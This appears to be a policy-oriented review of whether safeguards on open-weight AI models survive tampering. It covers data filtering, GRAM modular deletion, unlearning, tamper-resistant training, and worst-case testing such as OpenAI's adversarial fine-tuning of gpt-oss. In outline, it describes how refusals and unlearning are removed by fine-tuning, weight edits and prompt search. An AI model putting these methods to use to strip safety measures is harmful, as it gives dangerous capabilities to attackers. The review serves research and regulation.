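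Their retraining results are less favorable to document filtering, the kind used in *Deep Ignorance*. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much medical text as undoing an unlearning method called RMU. Undoing the best version of token filtering took 13 times as much as undoing RMU. The advantage of filtering over other safeguards thus varies a great deal with the filter, the subject and the safeguard it is compared with, so the factor of ten in *Deep Ignorance* shouldn't be treated as a constant.

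Filtering out the unwanted subject and also training against it may work better than filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered data with steps that deliberately made the model worse at medical text. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

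Filtering has worked less well on protein models than on language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes tests on models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters, which predict protein sequences much as a chatbot predicts words. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect tended to be greater in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins almost entirely restored the lost performance. Viral sequences are easy to find in public databases, so attackers wouldn't face the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues are counting on.

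None of these models is close to the size of a leading one. Thinking Machines' Inkling, for instance, has about 140 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models. The trend so far is mostly encouraging. Rathi and Radford found that filtering took away relatively more from larger models, as did the protein researchers. But larger models also learn faster, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse at some size if a very capable model can master a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful that a user supplies. They also found that restoring the medical knowledge took a smaller share of the original training effort as models grew.

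Errors in the filter are another worry at scale. Rathi and Radford's best classifier still mislabelled about 11% of tokens, judged against their reference labels, and adding even a few more errors at random made filtering noticeably less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting anything remotely suspicious, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that filtering needs to catch nearly all the relevant data, and that a model may still work out harmful information from harmless sources. If it does, the developer has to change the filter and pay for the whole training run again, or release the model anyway.

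### GRAM: storing dangerous knowledge where it can be deleted

Ordinary filtering leaves a developer with one model that lacks the removed knowledge for everyone. If the developer also wants a version for vetted virologists, it has to train a second model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both from a single training run. The technology company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic. The method is called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, and works as follows:

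1. Before training, the developer adds small groups of extra units to every layer of the model. Each group, or module, is reserved for one category of knowledge, such as virology. The rest of the model is the core.
2. The developer labels the training text by category.
3. When the model trains on general text, the core makes the predictions and learns from its errors. Now and then the software also switches on a random module, so that the core gets used to working with or without one.
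4. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the predictions together. The module always learns from the errors, while the core learns from them only some of the time. The other modules stay off.
5. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, and most of the virology knowledge goes with it.

If the core never learns from dual-use text, the knowledge stays well contained, but the model misses whatever that text could have taught it about science or language in general. Always letting the core learn from it spreads the knowledge, so deleting the module achieves little. The main experiment on dual-use subjects used a compromise, in which the core learned from this text half the time.

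Roland and colleagues score each model against an ordinary model trained on all the data. A score of 1 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and a score of 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. A lower score is better for a deleted subject.

The researchers began with a model of 26 million parameters and two million computer-written children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. On deleted topics, the models scored 0.77 with GRAM and 0.78 with ordinary filtering. After the researchers retrained the models on a small sample of the deleted stories, those scores rose to 0.86 and 0.87. The score for an unlearning method rose from 0.84 to 0.98, which means that method had removed little of the knowledge. The scores for GRAM and filtering are high even on deleted topics because a model that has never read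 a story about aliens can still predict most of the words in one, since the same words appear in other stories.

The next model had 800 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens in each of four categories: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM again came close to filtering, and required one training run instead of five. The researchers then repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the gap between models with and without the deleted subject widened as the models grew, though the two largest sizes had only one run each.

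GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. With half the labels removed, the deleted subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering (lower is better). Filtering has to treat unlabelled virology text as general text, so the whole model learns from it. GRAM's virology module, once specialised, seems to absorb much of that text. But the researchers removed the labels at random. In practice, a classifier would tend to fail on the same kinds of unusual document, and Roland and colleagues list this as an open question.

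The retraining test was much easier than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The simulated attacker had about half a million tokens per subject, roughly one six-hundredth as much, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the knowledge. They also point out that the improvement with size is relative: bigger models fall further behind an ordinary model of their own size on the deleted subjects, but are still better at those subjects than the smaller models. A regulator who cares about what an attacker could do with the weights would want to know how capable the model is in absolute terms.

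Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes its results as preliminary. Anthropic has not used the method, GRAM, in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. The tests measured how well the models predict text rather than how well they perform tasks, and nobody yet knows how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

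A developer who only wants to publish one safe model doesn't need GRAM, since filtering does the same job more simply. GRAM would appeal to a company that also wants to sell a more capable model. From one training run, the company could sell the complete model to vetted customers through a hosted service and publish the weights without the sensitive modules. A simpler alternative did about equally well in the main test. It trains a filtered model, then teaches it each sensitive subject through a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. The company would keep the adapters and publish the rest. GRAM worked better, however, when the researchers switched on several subjects at once. With either method, the company could offer both a safe open model and a fully capable paid one, which removes one of the stronger business objections to filtering.

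### Why hacking is harder to filter

Filtering seems to work best on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning any better than unfiltered ones. The team suspects that general tendencies, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, don't depend on particular knowledge that filtering could remove.

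Hacking probably falls in between. Some of it is specialised knowledge, such as catalogues of known attack techniques, but much of it is the ability to read code closely, find its flaws and try things until one works. A model learns this ability from the same material that makes it a good programmer. Tse and colleagues observe that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. One can at least make a sensible guess for virology, but a guess for hacking might include most of the world's published software.

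GRAM's results on cybersecurity are inconclusive because the data in that category were academic papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. The experiment showed that a developer can make a model worse at predicting such papers without harming its general performance. It did not test whether the model could still find a flaw in a program or write code to exploit it. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly, and hacking looks like the obvious candidate.

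Supplying a model with information also undermines filtering more for hacking than for making pathogens. In Ament and colleagues' Firefox tests, GLM-5.3 worked from published security fixes. A model trained without any documents about hacking could still read a fix if it could program. It might need more attempts, but an AI agent can test whether it has broken a program and try again. Someone making a pathogen can't check their work as quickly.

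Filtering might still help against hacking by removing enough specialised knowledge to slow down an unskilled attacker, but nobody seems to have published a test of this on a capable enough model.

### Stable Diffusion and Wan

The evidence from real use comes from image and video generators. In 2022, Stability AI released two generations of Stable Diffusion a few months apart. It trained the first on web images with little filtering, and removed adult content from the training images for the second. Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions of each on Civitai, a model-sharing site, and those of a later model, SDXL. The table gives their counts of versions tagged as sexual, the ratio of these to other versions, and an estimate of the number of other versions calculated from those two figures.

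| Model | Adult content in training data | Sexual versions | Ratio of sexual to other versions | Other versions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered out | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

Searches for sexual images showed a similar pattern. Kamachee and colleagues found 128 results for Stable Diffusion 2.x, compared with at least 179,345 for 1.x and 300,000 for SDXL. They see this as a success for filtering, but note that changes in the models' design or users' tastes may have contributed.

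The drop in sexual versions, from about 37,000 to 186, overstates the filter's effect, because hardly anyone adapted Stable Diffusion 2.x for any purpose. Other versions fell almost as steeply, from roughly 76,000 to 930. The ratio of sexual to other versions, which accounts for this, still fell by a little more than half.

However, the filter may have made the model unpopular. Users complained online that people had abandoned it because it couldn't produce sexual content. If they were right, filtering caused part of the overall collapse, and the ratio understates the filter's effect. Other users complained that the model was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, so the lack of sexual content can't be the whole explanation. The counts alone don't show how much each of these shortcomings contributed.

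People who wanted explicit images could also easily keep using Stable Diffusion 1.x, so they had little reason to retrain 2.x. The low numbers for 2.x therefore don't show how well it would have resisted retraining if it had been the only good model available, or that people made fewer abusive images overall. After the backlash, Stability AI appears to have resumed training on sexual content with SDXL, although the model's technical report doesn't say so, and sexual use rose again. The episode suggests that filtering can discourage misuse of a particular model, and that the developer may lose users as a result.

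Alibaba's video generator Wan is the counterexample. Alibaba wrote one sentence about this filtering in its technical report, stating that it scored all the training data for sexual content and removed what was inappropriate. Wan still became the leading open-weight model for pornographic video. Alibaba didn't reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details.

There are several possible reasons. The company may have set the threshold so high that only the most explicit material was removed, or the scoring may have missed a lot. Or the filter may have worked, and users then trained the model on what it lacked. Civitai hosts thousands of small add-ons that specialise video models for sexual content, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can always restore the ability to produce it. Wan's quality and popularity would have made that effort worthwhile, which it wasn't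 for Stable Diffusion 2.x. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to test the unmodified model, then measure how much retraining it took to produce explicit video.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If Alibaba filtered carelessly, regulators could require a better filter. If users undid a good filter, a better one might not have helped much, and regulators would need to consider how hard the model was to retrain. Both Alibaba and Stability AI could truthfully have told a regulator that they filtered their training data for sexual content.

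## Do safeguards added after pretraining survive tampering?

Safeguards added after pretraining mostly do not survive tampering. Someone who has the weights can remove a model's refusals with about 50 training examples, and can usually restore knowledge that a developer has "unlearned" almost as easily. Tamper-resistant training makes some attacks harder, but outside testers keep defeating it by training for longer or changing the settings. These safeguards still matter for most users, who never alter the weights.

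### What each method does to a model

Refusal training changes a model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place, so the developer is claiming only that the released model will refuse requests for help with a weapon.

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model, so that it can't give a correct answer even if it complies with a request. Developers can apply it to a finished model, which avoids the risk of having to repeat an expensive training run. But a low test score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or only hard to reach. Rosati and colleagues note that researchers have proposed that safeguards fail because they only make knowledge hard to reach.

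Tamper-resistant training is meant to change how a model responds to later retraining, so the released model may otherwise behave just like an ordinary one. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sort fifteen such methods into two strategies. "Anchoring" methods try to make harmful training ineffective, so that the model keeps refusing. "Self-destruction" methods let the harmful training work but make it damage the model's other abilities, so that the attacker ends up with a compliant model of little use. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) has the related goal of stopping a released model from later acquiring a chosen ability.

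Both strategies have the same weakness, according to Zloczower and colleagues. The developer has to guess what the attack will look like, and typically prepares for a small change to the weights or a short training run, but the attacker sees the finished weights before deciding how long to train.

### Refusals and the safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues published software that compares a model as released with the same model after someone has removed its safeguards. They call the difference in dangerous capability the "safety gap".

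They estimate it by multiplying two separate measurements, and call the result "effective dangerous capability". Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions (283 of them about biological weapons) that the model answers. Knowledge is the model's accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test that the *Deep Ignorance* team also used. A model with 85% accuracy would score 0.04 if it complied with 5% of requests and 0.81 if it complied with 95%.

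The researchers tested five Llama-3 models from Meta, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen-2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards in two ways: by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and by editing the weights directly, which needs no training. (They couldn't apply the second method to the 405-billion-parameter model on their hardware.)

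The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while those stripped of safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on the biology questions, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama to 85% for the largest. The original models had the knowledge but refused to provide it. Larger models had more of this knowledge, so the gap between what users could get from the original and stripped versions grew with size in both families.

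That growth follows mostly from how the gap is calculated. If a model refuses nearly everything before the attack and almost nothing after it, the gap roughly equals its test accuracy, and larger models do better on tests. The result is still useful because it shows what a developer misses by testing only the released version. Most of the original Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so a 405-billion-parameter model would have appeared about as safe as a tiny one.

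The scores are rough. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones in WMDP. Guessing also inflates the scores of small models, since a model that knew nothing could still get a quarter of the questions right.

A small gap could mean that the safeguards held or that the model had none to remove. GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, would have almost no gap on those tasks. A regulator should therefore look at how capable the model is without safeguards, and treat the gap as a measure of how misleading the ordinary tests were.

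Removing refusals doesn't have to make a model much worse at other things. The direct edit had almost no effect on quality. After fine-tuning, the models' answers to harmless trivia questions were typically 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the drop was smaller for larger models.

### Unlearning

In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the leading unlearning methods within dozens of training steps. By contrast, the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models still lagged well behind the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps.

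An attacker may not need to change the weights. *REBEL* (2026) describes a program that searches for prompts that recover supposedly deleted knowledge. When asked 100 questions from WMDP's biology section normally, unlearned models scored near the 25% expected from guessing. The program's prompts still got correct answers from them, so the models must have retained much of the knowledge.

Unlearning is difficult partly because people can ask for the same fact in many ways. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that a model may still reveal information when a question is rephrased, a contextual hint is added or the conversation goes on longer. It also argues that standard tests miss damage to a model's harmless knowledge, and adds safe, expert-level questions on subjects close to the forbidden ones. An unlearning method could do well on the usual tests by making a model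 bad at biology in general, which would make the model less useful to a hospital.

Better unlearning might solve some of these problems, but even perfect unlearning would not guarantee that a model resists retraining. Rosati and colleagues show that their mathematical argument about filtering also applies to unlearning, because removing every trace of the forbidden answers from a model's internal representation does not necessarily make the model harder to retrain.

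### Tamper-resistant training

The best-known early method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard still works afterwards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2024) presented TAR as the first method to withstand the paper's own extensive attacks, both for refusals and for restricting weapons-related knowledge.

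That December, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and an earlier method called RepNoise, which scrambles a model's internal response to harmful material. According to Zloczower and colleagues, changes as small as a different random seed, training schedule or prompt format overturned the original conclusions. Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. Developers often report that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers have confirmed several hundred at most.

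Two larger studies from 2026 suggest that little has changed. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 combinations of settings for each. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly a model complied with harmful requests. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model scored at least 0.74 under the attack that made it most harmful.

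Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering. TAR did best of these, lowering the worst result by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and the rest came from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would accept such a loss for a modest gain in safety.

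Zloczower and colleagues tested whether defences that work at first keep working if the attacker continues fine-tuning. They applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, making three passes through the examples at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.37 on the same kind of scale, and the smallest was 0.02. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

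One defence, VAA, did hold on one model. Zephyr with VAA never rose above 0.07, but it started out much less capable than ordinary Zephyr, scoring 0.43 compared with 0.66 on a set of general tests. On another model, Qwen3, the attack on VAA reduced capability to about 0.26, which is close to guessing. This counts as a success for the defender, since a model with so little capability left is of little use to a criminal. Each combination had only one run, so these exceptions need repeating before anyone relies on them.

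*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports the most encouraging recent result, from a method called PATCHER. The method simulates a long attack, records how the attack moved the model's weights, and trains the model to stay safe when its weights are moved in that direction. Reusing each simulated attack many times shortens training, but it still takes about 1.5 to 2 times as long as ordinary safety training.

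PATCHER's developers tested it mainly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After an attack with 200 harmful examples mixed into 800 maths problems, the model gave harmful answers to 18% of the requests in one test, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary refusal training. But the harmful examples came from the same collection that the developers had used for their simulated attacks. With examples from an unfamiliar collection, the figures were 71% and 76%. The protection also weakened as the attack dataset grew. PATCHER seems to work well against attacks that its developers anticipated. This is progress, but an open-weight release needs stronger protection.

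Even much more resistant safeguards might take an attacker little time or money to remove. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Tse and colleagues expect the barrier to be higher for the largest models, because fine-tuning or running them takes substantial computing power and expertise. But the safeguards themselves don't seem to get sturdier as models grow. Hossain and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

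### Losing safeguards by accident

People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. A company might fine-tune a model on its own documents to make it better at customer service, then find that it answers requests it used to decline. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the refusals, and the company's documents contain no examples of refusals to help preserve that behavior.

Hossain and colleagues included harmless fine-tuning among their nine attacks. It brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to an average harmfulness of 0.35, far below the 0.85 that deliberate attacks produced. That figure probably overstates the usual effect, because they picked the settings that did the most damage, and a company with no wish to cause harm wouldn't search for those. One hardened version of the model reached only 0.26, so defences that fail against a determined attacker may still reduce accidents.

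Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the weakened model may then reach other people, who can misuse it. The company that made this version was trying to improve something else, so it may not have tested whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Are weak safeguards worth having?

Even if anyone with some skill can remove refusals, they are still worth including, mainly because most people will use the model as they find it. A refusal can keep a teenager in distress from getting instructions for self-harm, or stop someone who would misuse a model on impulse but wouldn't spend an evening looking for a way around it. Refusals also provide a default for companies that build products on the model, which would otherwise have to add them themselves.

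Weak defences can also hold against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues tried a milder attack, with 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps. When they tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, harmfulness on one model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no version of the defence kept harmfulness below 0.82.

An attacker can download a copy whose safeguards someone else has removed. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Removing safeguards from a very large model takes more resources, but that gives little protection because only one person has to do it. Everyone else needs just enough hardware to run the result.

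Refusals therefore do almost nothing to stop people who are trying to get around them, though they are still useful with other users. Developers should include refusals because they take little effort to add, but refusals don't make it any safer to publish a model that could help someone build a weapon.

### What a regulator can infer

A regulator can infer from good refusals that ordinary users will get few harmful answers from the unmodified version. It should assess the risk of serious misuse as if the model had no refusals. A regulator can learn more when refusals are missing, because a developer that skips such a cheap and familiar precaution has probably given little thought to ordinary users' safety.

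Regulators should give unlearning slightly more credit, but only as a reason to investigate. A low score on the released model shows that simple questions don't bring out the knowledge. A little fine-tuning has often restored it, so a regulator should assume it is recoverable until someone has made a serious attempt to recover it and failed.

Tamper-resistant training shows that the developer has at least considered what happens after release. If independent testers confirm that the safeguard resists tampering, a regulator can conclude that it withstands the attacks they tried with the amount of training they used, but not that it would withstand twice as much. The regulator also shouldn't hold a lack of tamper-resistant training against a developer, because current methods can make a model much less useful and may protect it very little.

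## What tests would show that a safeguard works?

The best evidence that a safeguard works comes from a worst-case evaluation, in which skilled people try to remove the safeguard and then measure what the model can do. The strength of this evidence depends on which attacker the testers imitate, how much they spend and what they compare the model with. OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind on its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. The test showed that the model was not especially dangerous even after tampering, which does not establish that the safeguards worked.

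### Why testers have to alter the model

Developers usually test the model they are about to release, which can miss what it could do after someone retrains it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave gpt-oss a test that asks for long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. Human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it beat the experts.

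A score from the released model is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could get from it. Tests of refusals have the same limit. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, compares how 52 models handle biology questions that they should decline, and finds a spread of more than 90 percentage points. The comparison helps a company choose a model for its customers, but it reveals little about what someone could do with the weights after an evening of fine-tuning.

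If testers tamper with a model and fail to restore an ability, someone with a better method might still succeed. Their result is therefore another lower bound on the model's worst behaviour, though a more useful one. Tse and colleagues write that tampering gives a tighter upper bound, which seems too generous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that researchers don't yet know how to estimate the worst case rigorously. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A regulator can still ask for evidence of a more modest claim, that a particular kind of attacker, with a stated amount of money and time, probably couldn't restore the dangerous ability.

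Testers need the weights to produce this evidence. Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't retrain it freely, edit its weights or look at its internal workings. AISI rates full-access audits and filtering the training data as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risks.

The British and American governments jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 at a useful time, but with less access than they needed to find the worst case. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the agencies ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Their overall estimate relied on a single benchmark and had a wider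 margin of error than usual.

### Choosing an attacker and a budget

Testers should begin with a specific harm and a specific kind of person who might cause it. They can then set an attack budget, meaning the data, computing power, time and skill they allow the simulated attacker.

Developers are often vague about the attackers they have in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the published safety policies of twelve companies. Several refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without explaining what that means, and four describe no attacker. The start-up Magic is more precise and imagines a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Most of the twelve mainly sell closed models. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published little about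 which attackers they consider, although they can do least to stop an attacker after release.

Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five levels, and gives two complete profiles as examples. Zhang drew on the costs of past attacks to set the levels for money, which run from under $1,000 to over $10 million. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in today's money, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000.

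| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Criminal hacking group |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Can run a model independently | Can build tools around a model |
| Knowledge of the field | Graduate training in microbiology | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organisation | Works alone | Five people with an informal leader |
| Facilities | Shared university laboratory | Bought attack tools and rented infrastructure |
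| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to one week |

These profiles require different tests. The researcher already knows a lot of biology, so a quiz on biological facts wouldn't measure the help that matters. Zhang suggests testing whether the model can help an expert plan. The hackers are better at using AI but know less about their targets, so Zhang would test how much the model speeds up their research over several sessions. Evaluators can also use a profile to make smaller choices, such as whether to count a success within five attempts or within a hundred.

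But a tester who followed either profile literally would never alter the weights, because on Zhang's scale that takes more skill than the researcher or the hackers have. The researcher and the hackers could still download a version that someone else had altered. A good test therefore needs separate budgets for removing the safeguard and for using the altered model. For example, testers might spend $1 million tampering with a model, then see what a microbiologist with $1,000 could do with it. They should base the tampering budget on the most capable person likely to publish an altered copy.

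Tests of a safeguard don't need to cover attackers who could afford to build an equally capable model, since they could do that instead of removing the safeguard. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this comes to about $4 million, though staff, data and failed experiments would add a lot.

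Budgets also go out of date. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, discusses Evo 2, a model of DNA whose developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Other researchers partly restored the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. This used to take experience in computational biology, but GovAI argues that AI coding assistants are reducing how much is needed. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that if an assistant can do the engineering, a safeguard mostly just increases the resources an attacker needs. Testers in 2026 therefore shouldn't assume that a lack of programming skill will stop an attacker for long.

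### Attacking the model in several ways

Researchers have mostly tested tamper resistance with fine-tuning, but attackers can also edit the weights that produce refusals, merge the model with another one, delete some of its connections or store its weights less precisely. Casper and colleagues note that each of these can weaken a model's safety. Fine-tuning alone has many settings, and nobody yet knows which combinations testers can safely skip. Trying them all would cost too much. A sensible compromise is to try several kinds of attack briefly, then spend most of the budget on whichever works best.

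A failed attack may mean that the safeguard is strong, or that the testers attacked it badly, perhaps by choosing a poor learning rate, using the wrong documents or stopping too early. A developer who wants to publish the model has little reason to find out which. Casper and colleagues worry that, without common standards, developers will design superficial safeguards that pass the usual tests.

People often measure attacks in training steps, but the amount of text per step can vary widely. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on filtered models, each step of the longest attack covered about 30,000 tokens. Another team could run the same number of steps with a small fraction of that data. Reports should therefore also give the number of tokens, the computing cost and the hours of skilled work.

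### Comparing the results

The best way to check whether an attack is too weak is to repeat it on a model trained in the same way but without the safeguard. For a data filter, for example, if the attack makes the unfiltered model much better at the harmful task but barely improves the filtered one, the filter probably made the difference. If neither model improves, the attack was probably too weak to test the filter.

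A twin without the safeguard is expensive when the safeguard is data filtering, because the developer has to pay for a second training run. Developers of very large models could instead train smaller pairs, with and without filtering, at several sizes, though the trend might not hold for the full-sized model. For safeguards added after pretraining, a twin costs almost nothing because the developer only has to save a copy of the model before adding the safeguard.

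Testers can estimate a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk its release would add, by comparing it with other models. Existing open models are the most important comparison because an attacker can already download and alter them. Testers should tamper with these as well, or they will underestimate the capabilities already available. Closed models are useful reference points when experts have already studied how dangerous they are.

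Testers should then repeat the measurements after giving the model scientific papers, a search engine and other tools. They have to give the comparison models the same help and prevent cheating. For example, Wallace and colleagues used an AI model to list websites that contained solutions to their hacking challenges, then blocked those sites.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imitated an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. They assumed this attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They worked on the larger version of gpt-oss, which has 117 billion parameters, and used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, which train a model by rewarding good outputs.

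OpenAI researchers began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. This brought refusals close to 0% without making the model noticeably less capable. For biology, they also trained it to search the web while it worked, and gave it public and private collections of biology questions. In early tests, the model was worst at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they used o3, another OpenAI model, to insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

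For hacking, they trained a separate version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also tested the model on simulated networks, where it had to carry out a whole attack.

The table compares the altered gpt-oss with o3, which was closed, and with three open-weight rivals: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

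| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biological knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
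| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with web search |
| Professional hacking challenges | Slightly worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

Small differences in scores on these tests mean little. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, and it scored one point higher than o3 on hands-on knowledge. In OpenAI's model card, which reports results for the released version, o3 scored higher.

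The biology version did well on written questions but fell short of human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. The hacking version barely improved. The original had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and its failures were mostly general ones, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them.

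OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that neither altered version reached the company's "High" capability level, which in biology means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues also judged that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology, but not much. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025.

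That was a reasonable decision on this evidence. But gpt-oss passed because it wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous, and its safeguards contributed little that the researchers could measure. The researchers removed its refusals almost completely. OpenAI had also filtered the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To test the effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. The two models did about equally well at biology. They may differ in many other ways, but the comparison gives no reason to think the filtering made a difference.

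The researchers also didn't try training the model on the documents the filter had removed, which is the most obvious attack on a filter. They acknowledge that this might have improved the model further, as might larger datasets and better tools. But they also didn't tamper with the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already get. That error makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison, which is safer than a developer understating its model's risk.

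### What later models have changed

Developers of the best open-weight models can no longer rely on their models' limited ability, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, no model could complete a simulated network attack without hints. A year later, TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 had completed one. The networks were different, so the results don't directly measure progress, but managing time and using tools are clearly less of an obstacle than they were for gpt-oss.

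Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level, and that developers would then need new methods to keep releasing them safely. For such a model, a test like OpenAI's would probably show that the altered version is dangerous. The developer would then have to show that an attacker couldn't produce that version within a realistic budget, which OpenAI never had to do.

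The tests have also become harder to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss. The software that Dombrowski and colleagues published for removing safeguards can handle models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight high-end chips. A university group could have used it to attack gpt-oss, but would need much more equipment and engineering to attack Kimi K3.

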